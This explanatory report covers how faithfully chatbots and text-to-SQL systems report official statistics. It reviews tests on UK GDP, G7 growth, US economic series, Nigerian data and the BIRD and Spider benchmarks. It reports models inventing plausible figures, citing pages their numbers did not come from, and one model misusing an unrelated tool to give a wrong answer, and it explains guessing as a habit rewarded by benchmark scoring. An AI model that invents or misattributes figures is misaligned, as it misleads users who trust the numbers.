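# How faithfully language models answer questions from official statistics and databases

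## How a question in plain words becomes an official figure

Official statistics are figures that public bodies publish under professional rules, such as gross domestic product (GDP), inflation, unemployment and population. People used to look them up in printed tables and, later, on the websites of statistical offices. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic and social policy, noted that a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers now ask a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. A natural language interface is any system that takes a question in ordinary words and answers it from data, so a chatbot becomes one when somebody asks it for the inflation rate. ChatGPT sent US federal websites 12 million visits in August 2025, according to *Improving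 LLM Access to Federal Open Data* by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues.

How much to trust the reply depends a good deal on whether the chatbot got the figure from the model's memory, a web page, or a query to an official database.

### What makes a statistic official

An official figure comes from a body with a public duty to produce it, usually a national statistical office or a government department, which publishes its definitions and methods and openly corrects its own numbers. Charities, banks and newspapers also publish estimates, some of them very good, but these are not official. The OECD treats official figures as a public good in the economist's sense, meaning that one person's use takes nothing from another's and nobody can be kept from using them. This is why states, rather than markets, have traditionally supplied them. The OECD also ties public trust to the independence of statistical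 offices, and AI companies can draw on that trust but cannot create it themselves.

An official figure comes with metadata that describes its definition, period, coverage and revisions. Without this metadata, a figure can mislead even if it is correct.

### One question, several correct figures

Mendoza and colleagues at the US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for technologists, wrote a set of test questions for a pilot in 2025. One question was what percentage of residents of Wayne County, Michigan, which contains Detroit, experienced food insecurity in 2022. The intended source was PLACES, a collection of local health estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). PLACES gives two correct answers, 19.4 percent "raw" and 20.3 percent "age-adjusted".

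Neither number is a count. The procedure in CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs* starts from a national health survey of adults. CDC fits a model that links a person's answers to age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and the poverty of the county, and then applies the resulting probabilities to the people who live in each county. The raw (or "crude") figure is the estimate for Wayne County's adults as they are. Divide them into age groups, let *sᵢ* be the share of the county's adults in group *i*, and let *pᵢ* be the rate of food insecurity in that group. Then:

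raw rate = Σ *sᵢ pᵢ*

age-adjusted rate = Σ *wᵢ pᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the share of group *i* in a standard population, such as that of the United States in 2000. The adjusted rate is the rate Wayne County would have if its adults had the standard population's age structure. *Which should be reported, age-adjusted or weighted prevalences?*, a guidance note, describes it as "a hypothetical number". A food bank estimating need in the county should use the unadjusted rate, 19.4. An official comparing Wayne County with a county with many retirees should use 20.3 and the other county's adjusted rate. Wayne County's adjusted rate is probably higher than its unadjusted rate because its adults are older than the standard population and food insecurity is less common in old age.

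But nothing in the everyday question indicates that the answer should come from PLACES, and a web search finds other figures from about the same time. The Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes state rates in *Household Food Security in the United States in 2022*. Michigan runs its own survey and gives a result under *Nutrition, Physical Activity and Obesity Epidemiology*. The food-bank network Feeding America makes an unofficial estimate, which appears in Feeding America West Michigan's *1 in 7 People in West Michigan and the Upper Peninsula is Food Insecure* (2024). The news site Axios (2023) reported a local council's figure for Detroit.

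| Figure | Share of | Place | Period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | adults, raw | Wayne County | 2022 | PLACES |
| 20.3% | adults, age-adjusted | Wayne County | 2022 | PLACES |
| 11.9% | households | Michigan | average of 2020–22 | USDA Economic Research Service |
| 12.5% | adults | Michigan | 2021 or 2022 | Michigan's state survey |
| 14.2% | all people | Michigan | 2022 | Feeding America West Michigan |
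| 69% | households | Detroit | 2021 | Axios |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how food insecurity is measured. CDC's *Health-Related Social Needs* counts adults who reported that the food they bought always, usually or sometimes did not last, and that they had no money for more. USDA counts households, and classes one as food insecure only if it shows at least three signs of difficulty on a longer questionnaire. County Health Rankings' *Food Insecurity* gives another county rate for 2022, which covers the whole population, including children. Even specialists can confuse these groups, as Mendoza and colleagues did when they wrote "residents" in a question whose answer covers only adults.

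Place names can be ambiguous. Several states have a Wayne County, and TechSoup's page *Food Security in Wayne County* is about the one in Pennsylvania. Databases avoid this ambiguity by using codes, and 26163 identifies only the county in Michigan. The reference period matters as much. In 2022, 12.8 percent of US households were food insecure at some time during the year, but only 7.0 percent were during the 30 days before mid-December. A reply that gave 7.0 percent for "2022" would understate the annual rate by almost half.

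The vintage of a statistic, meaning the version published on a given date, before or after revisions, is a further source of confusion. According to CDC's *PLACES* (2024), the 2024 release draws on survey answers from 2022 for 36 of its 40 measures, so figures for 2022 are in a file labeled 2024. In July 2025, Mendoza and colleagues found that ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (Flash 2.5) wrongly used the 2022 release for 2022 data. The data dictionary in CDC's *PLACES and 500 Cities* lists the survey year behind every measure in every release, information that would have prevented the error. In December 2025, CDC gave the 2024 release a new identifier, and the old one now leads to CDC's *PLACES* (2025), so a program written in 2024 with the old identifier would keep running but read a different file.

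The last part of an official figure is its margin of error, which gives the range where the true value probably lies. USDA puts Michigan's 11.9 percent within 1.39 percentage points either way, at 90 percent confidence, so anything from about 10.5 to 13.3 percent is plausible. Axios reported that the state was "slightly above the national average" of 11.2 percent, but USDA's own test found no statistically significant difference. A chatbot or a careful human reader relying on the Axios page would repeat a comparison that USDA's data do not support. For county data, CDC's *Using the Data* advises never comparing estimates without their intervals.

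The same problem arises with topics other than food insecurity. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a talk from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists 20 places to look and 11 possible measures for the request "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 group of large economies.

### Memory, web pages and queries

In the simplest case, the model answers without consulting an outside source. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The weights contain no table of statistics. When a user asks about Wayne County, the model produces the digits that its weights make likely after those words. If thousands of training texts contained the figure, as with the population of France, the digits will usually be about right. Few texts contain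 a modelled rate for one county in one year, and the PLACES website itself probably contributed none. Mendoza and colleagues suspect that the companies that collect training text tend to skip pages of that kind. The model can still produce a well-formed percentage. Its training data also ends at some date, so even a figure it reproduces accurately may come from an old release.

On the second route, the model reads the web. It writes a query, a search engine returns pages from its index, a program fetches the text of some of them, and the model composes a reply from that text. For a figure to reach the model, its page must be in the index and the fetched text must include the figure. Many official sites fail the second condition. PLACES and the federal spending site USAspending load their figures through JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser after the page opens, and the search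 tools in the 2025 pilot apparently did not run it. The model got the page without the numbers and often relied instead on news articles and other third-party sources, some of them out of date. Agents that operate a full browser can open such a page, but they must then pick the right measure, county and year from its menus. A link under the answer doesn't establish that the number came from the linked page. Mendoza and colleagues found many answers that linked to PLACES but gave a number that had not come from there.

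The third route goes to the data. A database is a set of tables, its schema is the description of those tables, their columns and the links between them, and SQL is the standard language for querying them. Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary words into SQL. For Wayne County the result could look like this:

```sql
SELECT data_value
FROM places_county_2024
WHERE locationid = '26163' AND year = '2022' AND datavaluetypeid = 'CrdPrv'
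AND measure = 'Food insecurity in the past 12 months among adults';
```

The first line selects the column that holds the estimates. The second names the table, here a label for the county file of the 2024 release. The third keeps only the rows for Wayne County, Michigan, survey year 2022 and the crude rate, and the fourth keeps only the food insecurity measure. One row is left, with an estimate of 19.4.

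Small changes to the query give different results without producing an error message. The query returns 20.3 if it uses `AgeAdjPrv` instead of `CrdPrv`. It returns a figure for every Wayne County in the file if it uses the county's name instead of its code. If it leaves out the condition on `datavaluetypeid` and takes an average, the database combines the raw and adjusted rates into 19.85, a figure with no useful meaning.

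Outsiders can seldom query an agency's database directly. Instead, they use its API, a service that handles data requests from programs. A program sends the name of a dataset and some codes in a fixed format, and gets back a small structured record. Many international bodies, including the IMF and the OECD, use SDMX, the international standard for describing and exchanging official statistics. SDMX identifies a series by a string of codes for attributes such as frequency, country and indicator, and can include each figure's unit and status in the same message. PLACES runs on a different platform, Socrata, so a program that can get data from the IMF cannot necessarily get it from CDC.

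An MCP server takes over some of this work. It is a program that gives a model a set of defined tools for reaching a data source, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. If the user asks about Wayne County, the model reads the descriptions of the available tools, finds one that fetches PLACES data, and fills in the year, measure and type of area that the tool needs. The server builds and sends the API request, the API returns the record, and the model turns the record into a sentence. The model writes no SQL, but it still has to decide that the user meant 2022, the county and food insecurity, and to choose between the crude and the adjusted rate in the record.

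Tebrake argued that this kind of design rules out hallucination, because the model only writes a query and the database supplies the number. That is nearly right for made-up numbers, though the model could still miscopy the result. The design doesn't stop the model from querying the wrong data.

### Faithful answers and how they fail

A faithful answer gives what is in the source, for the measure, place and period the user meant, with the caveats that change its meaning. For the running example, it might read: "CDC estimates that 19.4 percent of adults in Wayne County, Michigan, were food insecure in 2022; to compare the county with others, use the age-adjusted rate, 20.3 percent." The OECD fears that details such as the reference period, a revision footnote and notes on method will be lost before they reach the user. Not all of these matter every time. A user who wants a rough idea of local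 need doesn't need the name of the regression model, but does need to know that the figure covers only adults.

Sometimes the faithful answer contains no figure. The CDC publishes no age-adjusted rates for census tracts, which are small subdivisions of a county, because some tracts have nobody in one of the age groups. It also warns that its method does not support tracking local change over time. A chatbot asked for a tract's age-adjusted rate or a local trend should explain these limits instead of giving a figure. This is called abstention, which means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when the system's confidence is too low.

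Answers fall short in three ways. The system may find no figure or use the wrong source, such as giving Michigan's 11.9 percent of households for Wayne County, or citing an old news story instead of the current release. It may invent a figure that no source contains, often called a hallucination. Or it may make a silent misreading, where it uses real data to answer a different question from the one asked and shows no error message. The 19.85 is a silent misreading, and so is the age-adjusted rate when the user wanted to know how many people need food.

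Models are most likely to invent figures when they answer from memory, to miss figures or use the wrong source when they read the web, and to misread data without any sign of error when they query a database. These are only tendencies, since a model can misread a web page as easily as a table. Access to a data source can also lead a model to answer when it otherwise would not. In August 2025 Mendoza and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 questions that their MCP server had no tool for, and it sometimes misused another tool and gave a wrong answer where, without the server, it had given none. An outsider can't always tell which kind of error occurred. Tebrake showed a debt-to-GDP figure of 117.1 from a generative AI prompt, while the IMF's October 2024 figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The 117.1 could come from an older vintage of the data or a different definition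 of debt, or it could be invented. Silent misreadings are the hardest to catch, because a user who looks the number up may well find it in the official table.

Researchers have studied these failures in several ways. Some ask chatbots for published figures and compare the replies with those figures. This measures what users actually encounter, but only for the questions chosen and the model version at the time. Others use text-to-SQL benchmarks, standard test sets that score large numbers of generated queries by execution accuracy, the share whose results match those of a reference query. These benchmarks allow exact comparison between models as long as the reference queries are right. Tests on survey and administrative data include the codes, gaps and sampling weights that tidy benchmark databases often lack. Experiments that put the same questions to a model with and without a data service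 can isolate the effect of access, but they tend to use few questions. Records from public interfaces show what people really ask, but they are a poor guide to error rates because nobody has worked out the right answers to most of those questions.

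## Tests of chatbots on published official figures

The most direct test of a chatbot is to ask for a published official figure and check the answer against it. Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, two British data scientists, ran this test on eleven chatbots and search tools on 4 and 5 June 2025. They wanted figures that few websites would carry, so they asked for the percentage change in the UK's GDP in each quarter of 1973. Their results are in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025).

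### UK growth in 1973

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 4.9, 0.2, -0.9 and -0.4 percent. The economy grew very fast in the first quarter and shrank in the second half of the year. These are some of the replies, all from tools with access to the web or running as online services:

| Tool | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS (official) | 4.9 | 0.2 | -0.9 | -0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | -0.9 | -0.4 |
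| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | -0.7 | -0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | -0.9 | -0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0 | 0.1 | -0.9 | -0.4 |
| Google search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 (also 3.4) | 3.7 (also 13.2) |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | -0.6 |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | -0.2 |

Only Gemini was right the first time. Copilot was right the second time it was given the same prompt. Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant gave no figures.

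ChatGPT's reply is wrong by 0.1 points in each of the first two quarters of 1973, and Nellis and Furness traced the errors to an older ONS page. ONS had two pages, at almost identical addresses, for what looked like the same series. One ended in 2018 and the other ran to 2025. ChatGPT had linked to the one ending in 2018, which did not include ONS's later revisions to those two quarters. It therefore gave official but outdated figures, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did a month later with the CDC's 2022 release. A House of Lords page that some of the tools cited has a third set of values.

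In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blames most of the errors on search engines that pick outdated pages. That explains ChatGPT's reply, but not the whole table. Copilot's first answer doesn't match the older ONS page either. Perplexity reported growth in all four quarters, although output fell in the second half of 1973, and a revision of a tenth of a point is too small to explain the difference.

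Google's summary probably went wrong in a different way. Multiplying the four official changes together gives 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037, so GDP in the last quarter of 1973 was 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, which matches Google's first figure for that quarter. At least for that value, the summary seems to have reported year-on-year growth when the question was about quarter-on-quarter growth. If so, it is a silent misreading, and Google's other figure for the same quarter, 13.2 percent, may measure something else again. Nellis conceded that GDP had seemed simple to ask for but turned out to be complicated because there are so many versions of it.

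When Claude refused to answer, its first source was the correct ONS page, but with the yearly series selected instead of the quarterly one. Nellis and Furness count refusals as failures, alongside wrong answers. But for somebody who needs the number, a refusal with a link to the right page is much better than the four percentages Perplexity stated confidently.

Repeating the question often changed the answer. Perplexity gave different figures each time, and ChatGPT, asked again on a later day, declined to answer and explained how to do the calculation. When Nellis and Furness asked again in September 2025, Google's search summary and Gemini agreed with each other, unlike in June. One question about one country can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often, and Nellis and Furness call for more worked examples.

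### Growth rates for seven countries

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) at the IMF asked ChatGPT for a table of the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest IMF *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt ten times in one conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation into which they had loaded the latest *Outlook*. ChatGPT was correct 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate ones and 14 percent with the document loaded. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the prompt and the design. The results are for ChatGPT as it was some time before the paper came out in March 2026.

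The percentages of correct answers must refer to parts of tables, most likely single figures. Each reply should have held 56 figures, for seven countries and eight years. If the team had marked whole tables right or wrong, ten replies could only score in steps of 10 percentage points and five replies in steps of 20, and none of the three results fits those steps. The results are therefore worse than they look, because guesses can match single figures by chance. If the team compared growth rates to one decimal place, a guess that falls at random within half a point of the published rate would match it exactly about one time in eleven, so a score of 14 or 17 percent is not far above what a well-informed guesser would get.

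The ten replies in the single conversation may amount to little more than one independent attempt that happened to go better than average. A chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation and tends to repeat a table it has already produced. The higher score therefore probably isn't a sign that practice helps.

It is more surprising that the source document didn't help. Chance may account for some of this, since there were only five prompts, all in the same conversation, and an early misreading could carry over into later answers. The *Outlook* is also a long report with most of its country figures in dense tables, and a program that converts such pages to plain text can lose track of which number belongs to which column. Many chat services pass only selected passages of a long file to the model, and these may not include the right table. The model also has older growth rates for the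 same countries in its weights, and nothing in the prompt stops it from using them. Any of these would produce the result, and the three scores can't distinguish between them. Claude had a similar problem with the ONS page, where it had the right document open but couldn't get the numbers it needed.

The phrase "latest issue" caused another difficulty in the runs without the document, because the model had to work out which issue was the latest. Each new issue can change the figures for past years as well as the forecasts.

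The IMF has a stake in the result, because the paper argues for StatGPT, the IMF's own system for querying official databases. But the team chose a request that an economist might easily make, and specified the publication, the countries and the years. Tebrake and colleagues also suggest a workaround for ordinary chatbots, in which the user begins with a broad question, narrows it to one dataset, and only then asks for particular figures.

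### Concepts, institutions and code

Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation in Washington, tested language models on several kinds of question about public education and workforce data. The models were good at defining terms and describing where to look for data. They did much worse when asked for a specific number, such as enrolment at a given school or the earnings of graduates from a given programme. A definition appears in many places in much the same words, while a school's enrolment may appear in only one row of one file and has a new value each year.

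The answers were even worse when the models had to write code, probably because several things must be right at once. A program that fetches graduate earnings needs the correct dataset, file layout, variable name, year and filter. If, for illustration, a model got each of these right 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole program would be right only 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). A wrong variable name will often crash the program, which alerts the user, but a wrong year usually won't.

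### Figures from memory

Nellis and Furness also ran two models offline on their own computer, so the models could answer only from their weights. One was a small DeepSeek model (R1, 8 billion parameters), which printed its working before it replied. Its output shows how a model can make up a statistic. It first stated that the UK economy grew by about 5 or 6 percent in 1973, then tried quarterly changes that would roughly add up to that, starting with 2, 0.5, 3 and -1. After several more attempts it settled on 4, 3, 5 and -2, which add up to 10. The final reply called these numbers hypothetical and recommended ONS. The other model, Meta's Llama 3.1, gave four different sets of figures in four runs, and Nellis and Furness report no such warning from it. Its value for the last quarter ranged from -0.9 to 3.6.

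Four answers from one model are too few to measure its memory. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) ran a much larger test. They asked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web search, for the values of four US economic series in every quarter since the 1940s. They asked each question ten times, averaged the replies and compared the average with the official series. The model is now old, so the study is most useful as a careful account of how memory fails.

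The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's figures and the official ones, so large errors count disproportionately.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
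| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment figures for the 2010s were almost exact. Its GDP figures followed the booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. This is partly because Crane and colleagues express GDP and industrial growth at annual rates, which makes a miss in a single quarter look about four times as large. Unemployment is also easier to get right because it seldom changes much in three months, so a model that has learned its rough level for a given year will be close in every quarter of that year. Errors are larger for earlier years, perhaps because less text about those years exists online. Crane and colleagues note that the economy was also more volatile then, and a model that produces a smoothed version of history would do worse in volatile times for that reason alone.

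A single reply is less reliable than the table suggests, because averaging removes some of the noise. The ten answers for the same quarter's GDP growth typically had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The spread hardly changed when Crane and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how freely it picks less likely words, to zero. A chatbot that has only partly learned a figure is unlikely to repeat it consistently, and Llama's shifting answers fit that pattern.

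Some of the errors are blends of different vintages. The first estimate of GDP for a quarter gets wide press coverage, and the later revisions get much less. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised growth rate, the reply that best fitted the data for 1980 to 2019 was approximately:

model's answer ≈ 0.59 × revised figure + 0.41 × first estimate

If the first estimate for a quarter were 2.0 percent and the revised one 3.0, the formula would give 2.6, a number that appears in neither release. When the model was asked for the first estimate instead, the weights changed only to 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure. The model can't reliably separate the two vintages even when the user specifies one.

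The model may also mix information from neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told it to use no information from after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to growth in the next quarter that professional forecasters had not expected. They found no relationship in a simple comparison, but did find one after controlling for past growth and the forecasters' expectations. This suggests that knowledge of the next quarter had leaked into the answers, though they call the evidence preliminary.

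The model's memory is also worst for recent figures, which people are most likely to ask about. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before April 2024, when the model's training data ended. Press releases and news stories cover a quarter's figures from the day they are published, but books and academic papers that discuss them appear months or years later. The model also gave figures for dates after its training data ended, as far as 2027. These were forecasts that followed smooth lines, and they missed the weak GDP figure for early 2025.

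The study's prompt encouraged this. At first the model often gave a range or no answer, which was inconvenient for the analysis, so the researchers instructed it always to answer and to avoid ranges. The table therefore shows how good the model's best guesses are, but not how often it would have guessed without that instruction.

More recent models still recall statistics for some countries much better than for others. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026) put 100 questions on demographic and health statistics to eight models, which also had to answer from memory. Each question had a version for Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and four Nigerian languages. In English, the three strongest models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6) answered 66 to 79 percent of the UK and US questions correctly, but only 28 or 29 percent of the Nigerian ones. No model scored above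 31 percent on Nigeria in any language. Asking in Yorùbá, the hardest of the languages for the models, lowered the average on Nigerian questions from 20 to 11 percent. Letting the models reply in English to a question in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so they mostly lacked the knowledge rather than the ability to express it.

Afolabi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96 percent of questions about culture and 98 percent of those about politics, but only 26 percent of 5,358 questions about statistics. Someone who first tested the model on capitals and presidents would trust its numbers far too much. Models also did worse on numbers in LocalBench, a 2025 test on US counties that Afolabi and colleagues cite, where they correctly answered 56.8 percent of narrative questions and under 15.5 percent of numerical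 ones.

They think the reason is the format of the statistics. Every figure in the test is public, but the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mainly ordinary prose. They also argue that the age of the data matters little, because chatbots did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census than on those about a 2024 survey. Only three of the 100 questions draw on the 2006 census, so this is weak evidence.

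The test has other weaknesses. As many as 81 of the Nigerian questions come from one survey report, so a model that had learned that report's contents would have scored much higher. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no person checked a sample of its grades. The models were instructed to reply with only the answer, which rules out caveats, and the grader marked refusals as wrong. A model that scored 28 percent therefore didn't necessarily invent figures for the other 72 percent.

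### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute invented answers to how developers train and grade models. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that did this well would still make errors, even if every statement in the text were true.

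The proof compares two tasks. One is to write a true statement. The other is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. To test the second task, the authors mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of errors in what the model writes then has a lower limit:

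error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. For example, if quarterly growth rates are given to one decimal place and each correct value has a hundred plausible wrong ones, |V|/|E| is 0.01. If a model misjudged 20 percent of the statements in the test, the share of wrong values among the growth rates it wrote would be at least 0.39 − δ.

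A model's accuracy depends on whether it can tell a true figure from a false one, which requires a pattern or enough repetition. Birthdays have no pattern. Under the theory, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Many official statistics are easier to learn than birthdays but don't follow a fixed rule. The unemployment rate is predictable from the quarter before, and newspapers repeat it often. One quarter's GDP growth is more like a birthday, and the enrolment of one college or a fertility rate from a Nigerian survey is even more so. That ordering matches the results of the Federal Reserve, Urban Institute and Nigerian tests, though none of them was designed to test the theory.

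A finished chatbot can avoid guessing despite the theorem, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never write a false statement. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing to later training and the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of those tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train for a high score will tend to get a model that guesses.

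Penalties for wrong answers would discourage models from guessing when they are unsure. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), so with a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. The paper recommends that developers change the scoring of the established tests, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in all the others.

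In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different wrong dates. An instruction to abstain is evidently not enough if the model can't tell that it doesn't know. The tests on official figures have the scoring flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticize, since none of them rewards a chatbot for saying that it doesn't have the number. NaijaFacts marks a refusal as an error, the Market Research Society's summary groups tools that refused with tools that were wrong, and Crane and colleagues ruled out refusals.

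Web search weakens the argument but does not refute it. A model that finds the right figures does not need to guess, but one that finds the page without its numbers, as Claude did with the ONS series, must still either guess or admit that it does not have them.

### Fresh figures and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Market Research Society, IMF or Urban Institute questions on the models of late 2026. The three teams have done only one retest, a September 2025 recheck of Google's tools, which showed only that the tools agreed with each other. These results therefore describe older versions of the chatbots. NaijaFacts comes closest to a current result, but it tests only what models remember, and most people now use chatbots that can search.

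*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about web search, although it was designed to test estimates made before official figures came out. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search, made hourly estimates of sixteen major US indicators, including GDP, inflation and unemployment. As a check, the models continued for five days after a release, and their estimates moved to the published value. They could evidently find an official figure once it was out.

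The conditions strongly favoured the models. The figures are among the most widely reported in the world, and the models searched for them while financial news sites were carrying them. The prompt also gave the exact title and unit, whether to use headline or core inflation, and whether growth meant a change on the previous month or the previous year. Nellis and Furness did not specify the comparison period, and Google's summary seems to have used the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues present the check as a sanity test and report no error rate for it.

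In the main part of their experiment, the best model, GPT-5, did about as well overall before the release as the consensus of professional forecasters. This suggests another risk. A user who asks for last month's inflation rate the day before it comes out could get an estimate so close to the official figure that they could not tell from the number alone that the statistical office had not yet published it.

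## Text-to-SQL benchmarks and the errors they miss

A system that queries a database has to write the right query, but it doesn't have to remember the UK's growth rates for 1973 or pick the right web page. Text-to-SQL benchmarks measure how well systems write these queries. Each item has a question in ordinary words, a database, and a reference query written for the benchmark and treated as the correct answer. Many items also include a hint that explains a term or a code.

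To score a model, a program runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. As a formula, the share of matches, or execution accuracy, is:

execution accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*R*(*mᵢ*, *Dᵢ*) = *R*(*rᵢ*, *Dᵢ*)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *mᵢ* is the model's query for question *i*, *rᵢ* is the reference query, and *R*(*q*, *D*) is the result of running query *q* on database *D*. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't, so a query that crashes scores 0.

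Comparing query results makes more sense than comparing query text, because two competent analysts can write very different queries for the same question. But the score is then only as reliable as the reference query, the test database and the definition of a match. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), the official procedure for the BIRD benchmark turns each result into an unordered set of rows. Because a set ignores duplicates and order, an otherwise correct query passes even if it lists the same school twice or ranks schools in the wrong order.

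### BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD has 12,751 pairs of questions and SQL queries on 95 databases, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The databases cover more than 37 fields, including healthcare, education and hockey, and keep the untidy values of their original sources. Developers practise on Dev, a public set of 1,534 questions, and the BIRD team scores their systems on a hidden test set of 1,789. Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 questions from Dev. The website reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96 percent.

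Spider 2.0, released in 2024, tests models on the kind of database that large companies run, with queries that often exceed 100 lines. The original paper, *Spider 2.0*, reports that a coding agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 73.0 percent on BIRD. Many companies report results on Spider 2.0-Snow, which XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website calls a self-contained text-to-SQL task. It has 547 questions for Snowflake, a commercial cloud database, and its databases have 812 columns on average. Reference queries are public for only 121 of the questions.

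Agentar-Scale-SQL, a system that makes many model calls for each question, had already reached 81.67 percent on BIRD's hidden test set in September 2025. These are some of the scores that other systems and models had by June 2026:

| System | Built on | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-SQL2 (Google) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.04% |
| Spektr-SQL (Amazon Ads) | several models | 78.31% |
| GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting | one model | about 72.8% |
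| Claude Opus 4.6 | one model | about 70.9% |

The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the Amazon figure comes from the team's own submission, *Spektr-SQL* (Kumar, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). The first set belongs to a single-model track, which, according to Google Cloud, restricts the extra retrieval and checking steps that often raise a score. Amazon's system combines several models and competes in another track. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, late 2026) reports top scores above 80 percent on BIRD and above 90 percent on Spider 2.0.

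Scores on Spider 2.0 rose from 21 to over 90 percent in about two years, although the two figures may come from different versions of the benchmark. A good model without special preparation scores lower. In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 113 Spider 2.0-Snow questions in June 2026, and 61.95 percent of its queries passed. The rate rose to 79.42 percent when they gave the model written hints that their system had distilled from its mistakes on the same questions. Correct results rose less on questions that had not supplied any hints. Some of the gap between an ordinary model and the top of the leaderboard may therefore come from practice on the benchmark.

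Accuracy also varies widely between databases, which an average doesn't show. Spektr-SQL got 90.7 percent of the Dev questions about superheroes right, but only 60.7 percent of those about thrombosis patients.

### An audit of the reference queries

All these scores assume that the reference queries are correct. Jin, Choi and colleagues (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026) checked this for the 498 unique questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries.

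An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first examined each item by running small test queries on the database, then wrote a report on anything that looked wrong. Two of the four researchers independently checked every report that alleged an error, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, the researchers searched other questions on the same databases for recurring mistakes. For Mini-Dev, they also added the errors found in an earlier audit by a team at Arcwise.

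On Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 items and the researchers confirmed 228 of them. The Arcwise audit added 23 that the agent had missed and the final search added 12, bringing the total to 263 faulty items out of 498, or 52.8 percent. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers confirmed 70 of the agent's 79 reports and ended with 76 faulty items out of 121, or 62.8 percent.

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types, and one item can have several:

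| Error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the logic of the question | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misunderstands the data or the schema | A question about schools also counts the rows for school districts | 152 | 44 |
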